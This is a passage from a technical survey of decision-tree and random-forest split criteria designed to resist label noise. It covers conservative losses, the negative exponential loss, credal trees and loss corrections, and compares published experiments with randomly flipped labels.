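The stopping condition must hold for every possible split, though, which is unlikely when the minimum leaf size is one. If every example in a region is truly negative but the one with the highest value of some feature has a flipped label, splitting off that example corrects one error and has a positive gain. The same is true whenever flipped labels outnumber correct ones in a run of examples starting at either end of a feature's range. In a large node of a truly pure region, the chance of this at one end of a continuous feature is about η/(1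 − η), which is 11% at a flip rate of 10% and 67% at 40%. Ten independent features have twenty such ends, so the node would stop only about 9% of the time at 10% noise and almost never at 40%.

In such a region, misclassification impurity lets the tree keep splitting, but only to trim small groups from the edges, so most of the examples stay together. Wilton and Ye report that early stopping occurs in practice and tends to prevent overfitting at high noise, even with a minimum leaf size of one. A larger minimum should strengthen this effect considerably, because at 30% noise a given group of 50 truly negative examples has a majority of flipped labels only about once in a thousand cases.

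### The negative exponential loss

Wilton and Ye looked for a loss with an adjustable amount of early stopping, to avoid underfitting at low noise. They work with two classes, and each node predicts a real-valued score that is positive for the positive class. The margin z of an example is the score if its label is positive and minus the score if its label is negative, so a negative margin means a wrong prediction. They define a distribution loss as F(−z), where F is any cumulative distribution function, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The loss never exceeds 1, which limits how much a single wrong label can contribute. This family includes the 0–1 loss, the sigmoid loss, which comes from a logistic distribution, and the ramp loss, which comes from a uniform distribution.

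Their new member of the family, the negative exponential loss, is

min{1, exp(−z − μ)},

where μ is zero or more. This is the exponential loss familiar from boosting, shifted and then capped at 1. The cap would make trouble for a neural network, because the loss is flat there and gives the training procedure no direction to move in. A tree needs only the impurity, and that has a simple formula.

A very high score brings the loss on the positives close to zero and gives each negative a loss of 1, for an average of q. A very low score gives p. A score between −μ and μ gives p · exp(−score − μ) + q · exp(score − μ), and the smallest value this expression can take is 2 exp(−μ) · √(pq). The impurity is the smallest of the three:

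impurity = min{p, q, λ√(pq)}, with λ = 2 exp(−μ).

At λ = 1 the square-root term is never the smallest, so the formula gives misclassification impurity. As λ approaches zero, the square-root term becomes the smallest everywhere, and the formula comes to rank splits as the square root of Gini impurity does. For values of λ in between, the impurity equals misclassification impurity when the minority share is below λ²/(1 + λ²) and the square-root term when it is above. The table applies the formula to splits A and B with their true labels.

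| λ | Minority share up to which it equals misclassification impurity | Gain of A | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.0146 | 0.0251 |
| 0.50 | 20% | 0.0541 | 0.0531 |
| 0.75 | 36% | 0.0625 | 0.0375 |
| 1.00 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

So λ affects how splits are ranked as well as when splitting stops. Low values favour splits with a nearly pure child, such as B, even more than entropy does. In the twenty-email example, the square root of Gini gives the prize split, which has a pure child, 1.8 times the gain of the link split, compared with 1.4 times for entropy and 1.2 times for Gini. Favouring pure children this strongly makes much less sense when labels are noisy than when they are clean.

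The formula also implies that the best λ should depend on the noise. In a region where all the true labels agree, a flip rate of η gives a minority share of about η. For misclassification impurity to apply there, λ must exceed √(η/(1 − η)), which is 0.33 at 10% noise, 0.50 at 20%, 0.65 at 30% and 0.82 at 40%. Below that value, any difference between the children produces a gain and the tree keeps splitting. In practice λ must be somewhat higher, because the shares in the children vary by chance.

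Wilton and Ye confusingly call both μ and λ robustness parameters, although one falls as the other rises. They describe a large μ as a way to ignore more mislabelled examples, but it makes λ small, which weakens early stopping. Trees are most robust when λ is near 1. The number of leaves is an unreliable guide to λ. Larger values usually gave smaller trees, but sometimes a small value gave the smallest, because a pure child needs no more splits.

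To choose λ, Wilton and Ye train on 80% of the noisy training set with each of the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and keep the value that gives the highest accuracy on the other 20%, whose labels are just as noisy. This doesn't require knowing the noise rate. Under symmetric noise the better tree should still score higher, as with pruning, but by a smaller margin, so a small validation set can easily lead to the wrong choice. On 20News, a collection of newsgroup posts, single trees at 40% noise averaged about 60% accuracy with a tuned λ and about 65% with λ fixed at 1, even though 1 was one of the values tried. Under class-conditional noise the better tree may not score higher at all, because a tree that reproduces the more common kind of error may match more of the noisy labels.

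For more than two classes, Wilton and Ye replace min(p, q) with one minus the largest class share and rescale the Gini term so that both parts have the same maximum at λ = 1. They derive only the two-class formula from a loss.

### Two other losses

Generalised cross-entropy came out of neural-network research as a compromise between cross-entropy and absolute error. If v is the probability that the model gives to an example's label, the loss is (1 − vᵗ)/t. It approaches cross-entropy as t goes to zero, and at t = 1 it is half the absolute error. For t between 0 and 1, the impurity with two classes is

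[1 − (p^(1/(1 − t)) + q^(1/(1 − t)))^(1 − t)] / t.

When t is 1 or more, the loss is conservative and misclassification impurity replaces the formula. Early stopping does not set in gradually as t rises from 0 to 1. For example, suppose a split divides a node with a 10% positive share into two equal halves with 5% and 15%. The Gini gain is 0.005. At t = 0.7, the value recommended for neural networks, the gain is only 0.0003, but the tree still makes the split because the gain is above zero. The gain reaches zero only at t = 1. Wilton and Ye found that values between 0 and 1 did not seem to make trees more robust. A minimum gain requirement might change that, but their trees had none.

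Yang, Gao and Li (2019), in *On the Robust Splitting Criterion of Random Forest*, derived an impurity from the ranking loss, which counts the pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive one does not get the higher score. All examples in a leaf get the same score, so every such pair within a leaf adds to the loss, and a split helps by sending the two members of a pair to children with different scores. Wilton and Ye consider this criterion the closest to their own, but note that it works only for two classes and does not adapt to the noise rate. In their tests, single trees grown with it did about as well as trees grown with Gini or entropy.

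### Credal trees

Joaquín Abellán and colleagues in Granada came to the problem from statistics rather than from losses. Their idea is that a handful of labels says little about the class shares at a node, so the criterion should treat the shares as uncertain. They use a model by the statistician Peter Walley, which adds s imaginary examples of unknown class to the N real ones. If n of the real examples belong to a class, its share can lie anywhere in the interval

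[n/(N + s), (n + s)/(N + s)].

The trees are named after the "credal set", the set of all class distributions that fit these intervals. A node's impurity is the largest entropy in this set. When s is at most 1, this maximum is easy to find by giving the imaginary examples to the rarest class, or sharing them among the rarest classes if several tie.

With s = 1, a pure node of four examples counts as if it held four of one class and one of the other, so its entropy is 0.72 bits instead of zero. A pure node of 400 examples has an entropy of 0.025 bits, while a node with a single example has 1 bit, the same as an even mix. A split therefore gains little by isolating one or two examples, as trees do when they fit wrong labels.

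The imprecise gain can also be negative, which is impossible for ordinary entropy gain. *Increasing diversity in Random Forest learning algorithm via imprecise probabilities* (Abellán, Mantas and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a node containing nine examples of one class and four of the other. One feature splits them into two groups, with class counts (5, 3) and (4, 1). Another splits them into three, with counts (2, 2), (5, 2) and (2, 0). Entropy gain is positive for both features and higher for the second, at 0.118 bits, so the tree would split on that one. With s = 1, the imprecise gain is about −0.023 bits for both, so the node becomes a leaf.

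In another of their examples, with fifteen examples of which five are positive, the chosen split changes each time s goes up by one.

| Split | s = 0 (ordinary entropy gain) | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 14 positive, and 1 of 1 | 0.113 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| 4 of 8 positive, and 1 of 7 | 0.109 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| 3 of 12 positive, and 2 of 3 | 0.086 | 0.042 | 0.025 |

Ordinary entropy gain puts first the split that cuts off a single example. At s = 1 that split comes last.

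Mantas and Abellán (2014), in *Credal decision trees in noisy domains*, built the idea into C4.5, a widely used tree algorithm that divides entropy gain by the feature's own entropy to avoid favouring features with many values. Their version, Credal-C4.5, replaces entropy gain with imprecise gain in this ratio, considers only features with above-average imprecise gain, and stops splitting when no score is positive. It keeps C4.5's pruning step and is identical to C4.5 at s = 0.

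In Mantas and Abellán's tests with injected label noise, the best s rose with the noise rate, from 0.25 at low rates to 1, the highest value they tried. They argue that noise moves the observed class shares away from the true ones, and that a larger s widens the credal set until the distribution it selects is close to the true one. This explanation can't be right for symmetric noise. A pure node with 40% of its labels flipped shows a 60/40 split, and choosing the distribution with the largest entropy moves the estimate closer to an even mix, further from the truth. The intervals also shrink as the node grows, while the distortion from noise stays the same.

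A better explanation is that s offsets the gains that arise by chance. As with Gini, even a useless split shows some entropy gain on average, about 0.72/n bits for n examples and two classes. The imaginary examples raise the entropy of a node with n examples and minority share m by roughly s · (1 − m) · log₂[(1 − m)/m] / n bits. After weighting by node size, this increase counts once for each of the two children and once for the parent, so a useless split loses that amount of gain on balance. In a truly pure region, where m is the flip rate, the loss cancels the average chance gain if s is about 0.25 at 10% noise, 0.45 at 20%, 0.84 at 30% and 2.1 at 40%. A tree picks the best of many splits, so it needs a larger s than this. Consistent with this, Abellán and colleagues got their best results at 20% and 30% noise with s = 4, using unpruned trees.

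In large nodes the imaginary examples have little effect, so a credal tree behaves like one that uses entropy, and label noise can change which split it prefers. With s = 1, split B scores higher than split A on clean labels (0.163 bits to 0.145), but A scores higher at 40% noise.

The noise rate is usually unknown, so later work tried to avoid choosing s by hand. *AdaptativeCC4.5* (Abellán Mulero, Mantas Ruiz and García Castellano, 2018) added a rough estimator of class noise to Credal-C4.5. The credal forest of Abellán and colleagues draws a random s between 1 and 3.5 for each tree, so the user doesn't have to tune s. The random draws also make the trees differ more, which helps when they vote. *A New Robust Classifier on Noise Domains* (Abellán, Castellano and Mantas, 2017) combined Credal-C4.5 trees by bagging.

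### Why corrections from deep learning change so little

In *Exploring Loss Design Techniques for Decision Tree Robustness to Label Noise*, Sztukiewicz, Good and Dubrawski (2024) examined two standard deep-learning remedies for noisy labels, loss correction and symmetric losses. They concluded that neither is effective for decision trees, although both should be easy to carry over if every loss yields an impurity.

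Loss correction assumes that the flip rates are known. The forward version uses these rates to convert the model's prediction into the expected share of positive noisy labels, then compares that with the noisy label. At 30% symmetric noise, for example, a prediction of 90% positive becomes 66%. A neural network trained this way learns to predict the true probabilities. In a tree, however, each leaf's value is fitted separately. With the correction, a leaf with 66% positive labels predicts 90% instead of 66%, but the 90% is converted back to 66% before the loss is computed, so the loss is the same as without correction. Sztukiewicz and colleagues prove that this holds for any tree structure and any loss whose best leaf value is the average label, which includes squared error and cross-entropy. All gains stay the same, so the algorithm picks the same splits.

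The proof allows leaf values that are not probabilities. For example, at 30% noise, a leaf with 80% positive labels would have to predict 125%. The theorem doesn't cover trees whose leaf values are capped at 100%. In such a tree, this leaf's loss would be higher than the theorem assumes, and some splits that isolate very pure groups would lose part of their gain.

Forward correction does change the leaf values, and so corrects probabilities that noise has pulled towards one half, such as those used by the bank that acts only on risks above 80%. Under class-conditional noise it can also correct the vote, with the same effect as adjusting the voting threshold to the known flip rates. Sztukiewicz and colleagues expect few votes to change because the true class is typically still the most frequent label. Their experiments contain only symmetric noise, under which this holds in any leaf with enough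 examples.

Backward correction changes the labels instead. At 30% symmetric noise, it replaces a positive label with the pair 1.75 for positive and −0.75 for negative, so that the average over many noisy labels equals the true class shares. Training then amounts to fitting an ordinary tree to the new labels. Sztukiewicz and colleagues point out that, unlike forward correction, this can change the structure of the tree. With Gini gain and symmetric noise, however, the algebra behind noise tolerance also shows that the correction multiplies the gain of every split by the same number, 6.25 at 30% noise, so the ranking of splits doesn't change.

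They tested both corrections on six small and medium-sized data sets with noise rates from 0 to 40%, using single trees, random forests and extremely randomised trees, a variant of random forests that draws split thresholds at random. The table gives the average weighted F1 scores for single trees on three of the data sets. Weighted F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

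| Data set | Clean labels | 40% noise, no correction | 40% noise, forward | 40% noise, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (150 examples) | 0.946 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.598 |
| Optdigits (5,620) | 0.903 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.520 |
| Pendigits (10,992) | 0.966 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.556 |

The last three columns differ from each other by less than the scores vary across the test folds. Random forests scored far higher on the two sets of handwritten digits, about 0.95 at 40% noise, and the corrections made no real difference there either.

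The argument against symmetric losses is purely theoretical. A loss is symmetric if, for any prediction, its values under all possible labels add up to the same constant, as they do for absolute error. Sztukiewicz and colleagues state that the best leaf value under such a loss is always the most frequent class, so many splits have zero gain. They therefore call symmetric losses unsuitable for growing trees. Their proof has a sign error, and the general statement needs an extra condition, such as the upper limit in the definition of conservative losses. Wilton and Ye's theorem shows that the conclusion does hold for absolute error and the 0–1 loss.

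Both papers describe the same reluctance to split. Wilton and Ye regard it as protection against noise, while Sztukiewicz and colleagues regard it as a failure to grow the tree. Each view fits some data. Sztukiewicz and colleagues worry mainly about unbalanced classes, and they are right to. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent and a split isolates a group of 150 that contains 70 of the frauds. The fraud rate is 47% in this group and 0.3% elsewhere, but most payments on both sides are legitimate, so the misclassification gain is zero. When classes are balanced and many labels are wrong, the same reluctance is an advantage. Only Wilton and Ye tested this, and they found that conservative losses usually do well at high noise.

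### Work since 2024

Few newer split criteria seem to have been designed for label noise. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* repeats the conclusion that corrections from deep learning help trees little, and calls for techniques made for trees. Its own contribution is a diagnostic that separates variation caused by labels within leaves from variation caused by changes in the tree's structure. *A Hybrid Tsallis-Polarization Impurity Measure for Decision Trees* (2026) introduces an impurity measure and compares 23 measures on seven data sets, but its stated goals are theoretical soundness, sensitivity and fast computation.

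New robust losses keep appearing, including two built from simple one-variable functions in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026). Their usefulness as split criteria would depend on the impurities they lead to, and a conservative loss would only produce misclassification impurity again. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that robust losses tend to converge slowly and underfit, sometimes performing worse than ordinary losses. Trees can also underfit with robust losses, but because of early stopping rather than slow convergence.

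For boosted trees, *ITBoost* (2026) weights the training examples rather than changing the split criterion. It assumes that mislabelled examples leave more complex patterns in the errors of successive trees. The paper excludes systematic and adversarial label errors because they tend to leave simple, stable patterns.

### Ranking, stopping or vote

The methods differ in whether they change the ranking of splits, the point at which the tree stops or the vote in its leaves.

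| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Conservative losses | Ranking, with many ties, and stopping |
| Negative exponential loss | Ranking and stopping, to a degree set by λ |
| Generalised cross-entropy with t below 1 | Ranking |
| Ranking-loss impurity | Ranking |
| Credal criteria | Ranking and stopping, mainly in small nodes |
| Forward correction | Leaf values, and the vote if the classes have different flip rates |
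| Backward correction, with Gini gain and symmetric noise | Leaf values |

According to Wilton and Ye, the method proposed in *Improving Robustness of Random Forest Under Label Noise* adjusts the leaf labels of a trained forest, so it also belongs with the methods that change the vote.

Under symmetric noise, Gini gain already ranks splits correctly if the nodes are large enough, so a new criterion can help more by stopping the tree before its nodes become too small than by changing how splits are ranked. A minimum leaf size also does this, and it works with any criterion. Wilton and Ye argue that their method is more flexible because it allows large and small leaves in the same tree. However, they let every tree in their comparison grow down to single examples, so nothing kept the nodes of the Gini and entropy trees from becoming too small.

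## Experiments with randomly flipped labels

In the usual experiment, researchers take data with labels they trust, flip some of the training labels at random, grow a tree or a forest, and measure its accuracy on test examples with their original labels. In the published results, the minimum leaf size affects accuracy at least as much as the split criterion does.

### A checkerboard with a known answer

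Ghosh and colleagues tested leaf size on artificial data. The points are spread evenly over a square of four equal cells, with diagonally opposite cells in the same class. Three splits describe the pattern perfectly, but a greedy algorithm has trouble choosing the first because useful splits appear only further down the tree. Any horizontal or vertical cut across the whole square leaves both sides half positive, so every candidate at the root has a true gain of zero and the algorithm picks among them by chance, even with clean labels.

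With 20,000 training examples, trees with very small leaves were not robust. A minimum of 50 examples per leaf was enough to make them robust to 30% noise. This agrees with the bound on leaf votes, which requires 37 examples in a pure leaf at that noise rate. Ghosh and colleagues also varied the training set size. A tree reached 95% accuracy with 400 examples at 20% noise and needed 4,000 at 40%, a tenfold increase compared with the ninefold increase the bound predicts.

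A further test used 30,000 points, 60% for training, and a minimum leaf size of 250. On one board, a Gini tree's accuracy fell only from 99.95% on clean labels to 98.97% at 40% noise. On another, with sixteen cells, it fell from 99.8% to 95.2%. With flip rates of 40% for one class and 20% for the other, Gini trees scored between 97.4% and 99.9% on these two boards and two simpler problems.

In the two simpler problems, a straight line separates the classes, and the larger class makes up 90% of the data in one and 80% in the other. At 40% noise, trees kept at least 99.7% accuracy. A linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, dropped to 90.0% and 80.0%, the same accuracy as always predicting the larger class.

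### Real data with at least 50 examples per leaf

Ghosh and colleagues then trained single Gini trees and forests of 100 trees on six two-class data sets from the public UCI repository, with a minimum leaf size of 50 for both. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent. The second column is the share of examples in the larger class.

| Data set (examples) | Larger class | Tree, clean | Tree, 40% noise | Forest, clean | Forest, 40% noise | SVM, clean | SVM, 40% noise |
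|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (683) | 65 | 92.4 | 83.7 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 96.4 | 83.5 |
| German credit (1,000) | 70 | 72.1 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 60.9 |
| Splice (3,175) | 52 | 91.4 | 73.6 | 94.6 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 67.2 |
| Spam (4,601) | 61 | 89.0 | 79.6 | 91.8 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 69.2 |
| White wine (4,898) | 67 | 75.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 61.5 |
| Magic (19,020) | 65 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 85.8 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 71.5 |

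Single trees lost no more than two percentage points at 20% noise, and most of the damage came at higher rates. On the spam data with 30% noise, the tree scored 84.1% and the forest scored 91.7%. At 40% noise, the tree's score fell to 79.6%.

The German credit forest appears perfectly robust only because it never did better than always predicting the larger class. The wine tree had fallen to the same level at 40% noise. The results at 40% also vary a lot between runs. For example, the standard deviation for the tree on the splice data is 8 points.

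These experiments used only Gini impurity. Ghosh and colleagues report that trees grown with the twoing rule or misclassification impurity performed similarly, but give no figures for either.

### Single trees that grow down to one example

*Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* compares many criteria, but its trees have no depth limit and can have leaves with a single example. The six data sets were each reduced to two classes. In MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the classes are even and odd numbers. UNSW-NB15 contains records of network traffic labelled as attacks or harmless, and Mushrooms separates edible from poisonous species. Wilton and Ye corrupted each training set five times and averaged the results.

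Covertype, with about 465,000 training examples, shows how the criteria diverge as noise increases. The figures are accuracies of single trees in per cent.

| Criterion | Clean | 10% noise | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 95.1 | 84.9 | 75.4 | 66.5 | 58.0 |
| Entropy | 95.5 | 85.2 | 75.7 | 66.8 | 58.1 |
| Twoing | 85.4 | 79.2 | 72.3 | 65.3 | 57.7 |
| Credal, s = 1 | 95.3 | 88.4 | 78.3 | 68.3 | 58.9 |
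| Misclassification | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| Negative exponential, tuned λ | 94.9 | 89.4 | 85.9 | 79.6 | 76.4 |

Misclassification impurity gives a mediocre tree that noise hardly changes. Gini and entropy give an excellent tree on clean labels but a very poor one at 40% noise. The negative exponential loss nearly matches the better of Gini and misclassification impurity on clean labels and at 40% noise, and it beats both from 10% to 30%. At 20%, it leads Gini by 10.5 points and misclassification impurity by 8.8. This is the best evidence that an intermediate λ is useful in itself, not just as a way to switch between two existing criteria.

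At 40% noise the pattern is similar on the other data sets.

| Data set | Gini, clean | Gini, 40% noise | Entropy, 40% | Credal, 40% | Misclassification, 40% | Negative exponential, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even or odd | 94.1 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| 20News | 74.9 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 55.7 | 64.5 | 59.8 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 86.3 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| Mushrooms | 100.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
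| Covertype | 95.1 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 58.9 | 77.0 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle | 74.4 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 68.0 | 67.7 |

The accuracies in the Gini column are close to what memorising single labels would produce. Suppose that each prediction of a fully grown tree copies the label of one training example, and that with clean labels this would be right with probability A. After symmetric noise at rate η, the copied label is right with probability (1 − 2η)A + η. At 40% noise the formula gives 60.0% for Mushrooms, 59.0% for Covertype and 55.0% for 20News, against measured accuracies of 59.1%, 58.0% and 54.9%. It comes within 1.2 points on all six data sets, so there is no sign that poor ranking of splits also lowered the Gini trees' accuracy.

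This also explains why the Gini trees of Ghosh and colleagues did much better under the same noise. Their tree on the Magic dataset based each prediction on at least 50 labels and scored 78.3% at 40% noise, whereas it would have scored about 57% if it had copied single labels.

Entropy, unlike Gini, fails the formal test of noise tolerance, but in these trees it is never clearly worse. When each leaf repeats one label, an occasional change in the order of two similar splits makes no visible difference.

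With two classes, the twoing rule and Gini gain should produce the same tree, but on clean Covertype labels the reported accuracies are 85.4% for twoing and 95.1% for Gini gain. Something other than the criterion must differ, perhaps how the program searches for thresholds or breaks ties. The low twoing scores are therefore not good evidence against the rule itself, and they suggest that implementation details can matter as much as the choice of impurity.

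The conservative criteria can lose their advantage when there are more classes. With all ten digits and 40% noise, single trees scored 76.2% with the negative exponential loss, 77.7% with misclassification impurity and 50.8% with Gini. But on the full 20News task, which has twenty newsgroups, the three scored 21.2%, 21.1% and 21.3%, respectively. Trees did poorly on that task even with clean labels, where Gini reached only 33.9%.

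On clean labels, the ranking sometimes reverses. Misclassification impurity scores about 18 points lower on two-class Covertype, 6 lower on MNIST and 5 lower on UNSW-NB15. With tuning, the negative exponential loss avoids nearly all of this drop.

### When the two classes have different error rates

Wilton and Ye also flipped 10% of the labels in one class and 30% in the other, and then 20% and 40%. At 20% and 40%, single trees grown with the negative exponential loss were still more accurate than those grown with Gini on Mushrooms (97.9% against 66.7%) and UNSW-NB15 (83.1% against 64.0%). They were no longer more accurate on CIFAR-10 (61.9% against 62.0%).

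Misclassification impurity loses more accuracy under unequal noise rates. On Covertype with 10% and 30% noise, its single trees scored 73.7%, compared with 75.5% for Gini and 81.2% for the negative exponential loss. The drop was worse in forests, where misclassification impurity was the weakest of the eight criteria on four of the six data sets at 20% and 40% noise. Its CIFAR-10 forest scored 60.6%, compared with 75.8% for Gini, although the two were about 5 points apart at a uniform 30%.

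This fits the theory that unequal flip rates can change the ranking of splits by misclassification gain but not by Gini gain. The Gini forest also lost accuracy, because the majority vote shifts whichever criterion is used.

A few scores rose with noise. The negative exponential forest scored 89.6% on UNSW-NB15 at noise rates of 10% and 30%, compared with 87.3% on clean labels. The noise may simply have shifted the vote towards one class in a way that suited that test set.

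### What changes in a forest

Wilton and Ye repeated all of these experiments with forests of 100 trees, again allowing leaves with only one example. The next table gives the two-class results at 40% noise.

| Data set | Gini, clean | Gini, 40% noise | Entropy, 40% | Credal, 40% | Misclassification, 40% | Negative exponential, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even or odd | 98.2 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 84.7 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
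| 20News | 86.1 | 73.1 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 87.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 72.7 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| Mushrooms | 100.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 74.2 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Covertype | 97.8 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle | 85.7 | 75.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 72.1 | 76.1 |

Averaging alone raised the Gini score by 27 points on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, but by less than 4 on Mushrooms. Changing the criterion brings little further improvement where averaging works well. On 20News and CIFAR-10, the negative exponential loss does about as well as entropy, and misclassification impurity does worse than Gini. The loss still improves the score a great deal on Mushrooms, and by about 9 to 13 points on UNSW-NB15 and Covertype. The twoing forests scored higher than the Gini forests, with 71.6% on Covertype and 87.7% on MNIST, which again suggests that the two programs differ in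 more than the formula.

At lower noise rates the criterion usually matters less. At 20% noise, the MNIST forests scored 97.7% with Gini, 97.5% with the negative exponential loss and 91.8% with misclassification impurity. On UNSW-NB15 the ranking clearly reversed, with Gini at 84.9% and the negative exponential loss at 82.6%. The negative exponential loss scored higher at both 10% noise (87.0%) and 30% noise (86.4%). More noise should not help a forest, so the drop at 20% is probably due to the tuning, which tried only five values of λ and compared them using noisy labels.

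With more than two classes, forests nearly eliminated the differences between criteria, except for misclassification impurity on Covertype. At 40% noise on all ten digits, Gini scored 96.7%, the negative exponential loss 96.4% and misclassification impurity 96.1%. On the seven classes of Covertype, Gini scored 88.1% and the negative exponential loss 89.2%, but misclassification impurity scored 73.8% because its trees underfit at every noise rate and averaging trees does not correct underfitting.

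### Credal trees and forests

Wilton and Ye's comparison also includes the Credal-C4.5 criterion with s = 1, the value Mantas and Abellán recommended. It helped most at low and moderate noise. On Mushrooms, single credal trees scored 99.7% at 10% noise, compared with 84.8% for Gini trees, and 95.2% at 20% noise, compared with 77.9%. At 40% noise, the lead shrank to 7 points. On two-class MNIST, 20News and CIFAR-10, the credal trees were close to the Gini trees at every noise rate.

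Credal trees did better against the negative exponential loss on Covertype, which has seven classes. They led 89.7% to 87.0% with 10% noise, and the two tied at 82.6% with 20% noise. With 40% noise, the negative exponential loss led by 12 percentage points.

The fading advantage is expected with a fixed s, because higher noise rates require a larger s to offset chance gains. A comparison that fixes s at 1 but tunes λ for each data set therefore disadvantages the credal criterion at high noise.

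In forests with s = 1, credal splitting scored 11 points higher than Gini on Mushrooms at 40% noise, but only 1 to 2 points higher on UNSW-NB15 and Covertype, and almost no higher on the image data. At 20% and 40% class-conditional noise, it scored highest of all the criteria on MNIST, 20News and CIFAR-10, but beat Gini by only about one point.

### Two findings on forests that seem to disagree

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, concluded that random flips seriously damage ordinary forests. They flipped between 10% and 35% of the training labels in four two-class data sets, after balancing the classes to roughly equal size. They call this an attack, but they chose the examples at random, so it amounts to symmetric noise.

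The remedy is an ensemble of up to 21 forests, each trained on a separate part of the data. A hash function maps each example's feature values to a number, which determines the example's group. The procedure then divides each group evenly among the forests, and the trained forests vote. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| Data set (training examples) | One forest, clean | One forest, 20% flips | One forest, 35% flips | 21 forests, clean | 21 forests, 20% flips | 21 forests, 35% flips |
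|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules (1,628) | 91.9 | 84.3 | 69.5 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Android malware (11,607) | 98.8 | 92.2 | 76.3 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| Spambase (2,901) | 94.9 | 88.8 | 77.5 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 90.2 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (864) | 69.9 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 67.6 | 65.3 | 58.3 |

Splitting the data among 21 forests lowers scores on clean labels by 1.7 to 4.8 points, because each forest learns from only a twenty-first of the examples. Using three forests reduces this loss but gives less protection against flipped labels. On Spambase, three forests scored 93.4% with clean labels and 83.8% with 35% of the labels flipped. The retinopathy data leaves about 41 examples for each of 21 forests, too few for the method to help much.

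Corrupting features instead of labels, by setting values to zero or replacing them with misleading or impossible ones, lowered a single forest's score by only 0.4 points on average. On the malware data, three forests trained in parallel took 2.3 seconds, compared with 3.2 for one forest, but memory use rose from about 1 GB to as much as 3.75 GB.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026) found the opposite in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They trained forests of 100 trees on 8,000 images from MNIST and, separately, on 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Both datasets have ten classes. With 20% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones, accuracy fell from 94.75% to 94.00% on MNIST and from 84.55% to 84.35% on Fashion-MNIST. The largest drop at any flip rate was 0.75 points. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, lost 7 points on MNIST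 with 20% of the labels flipped.

Each of these figures comes from a single run and 2,000 test images, so a difference of half a point is within chance. The Fashion-MNIST forest even lost more at 5% noise than at 20%. That the drops are small is nonetheless clear. (The same forests were easy to subvert in another way. When Khan and Abusaqer added a small white square to 5% of the training images and labelled them all as one class, at least 99% of test images with the square went to that class. This changes features as well as labels.)

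The noise rates explain part of the disagreement, since Khan and Abusaqer stopped at 20% and Anisetti and colleagues saw their largest losses at 35%. But the forests of Anisetti and colleagues had already lost 6 to 8 points at 20%. Training set size does not explain the rest, because the forest trained on the malware data lost 6.6 points even though that dataset is larger than Khan and Abusaqer's samples.

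Wilton and Ye's forests make it possible to separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of the data. Their Gini forests lost the following number of percentage points.

| Data set | Two classes, 20% noise | Two classes, 40% noise | Original classes, 20% noise | Original classes, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Covertype | 8.6 | 31.6 | 1.9 | 9.2 |
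| Mushrooms | 14.0 | 37.1 | same two classes | same two classes |

On MNIST, 20% noise barely affects a forest, even with two classes. Khan and Abusaqer therefore chose data on which forests are unusually robust, and a task with ten classes, where each wrong label gets only a ninth of the errors. At 40% noise, a forest's robustness on MNIST depends almost entirely on the number of classes. The same explanation fits the tests by Sztukiewicz and colleagues, in which random forests scored high on handwritten digits at 40% noise.

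The same kind of trees withstand label noise much better on some data sets than on others, and a rough calculation suggests that the main reason is the number of different labels behind each vote. At 40% noise, a single label in a pure region is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of twenty-five 85%. The two-class MNIST forest, after adjusting for its errors on clean data, performs like a vote of 25 to 30 independent labels, the Covertype forest like one of three to five, and the Mushrooms forest like one of fewer than three. Perhaps so many mushroom records are nearly identical that most trees end at the same training example, while MNIST trees that look at different pixels end at different digits.

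By the same calculation, the single forest on the malware data behaves like a vote of about five labels, which is right about 77% of the time at 35% noise. If 21 forests are each right that often and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right more than 99% of the time. The forests share no examples, so flips in one forest's training data do not affect the others. Each forest still trains on the same share of wrong labels, but partitioning works here because the final vote draws on many more labels.

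### Criterion, leaf size or averaging

A larger minimum leaf size should have the same effect. We can check this on the spam data, which both Ghosh and colleagues and Anisetti and colleagues used. For the forest settings, Anisetti and colleagues refer to the documentation of Weka, the software they used. By default, Weka allows leaves with one example.

| Method on the spam data | Clean labels | 30% noise |
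|---|---|---|
| Single tree, at least 50 examples per leaf | 89.0 | 84.1 |
| One forest, Weka settings | 94.9 | 84.1 |
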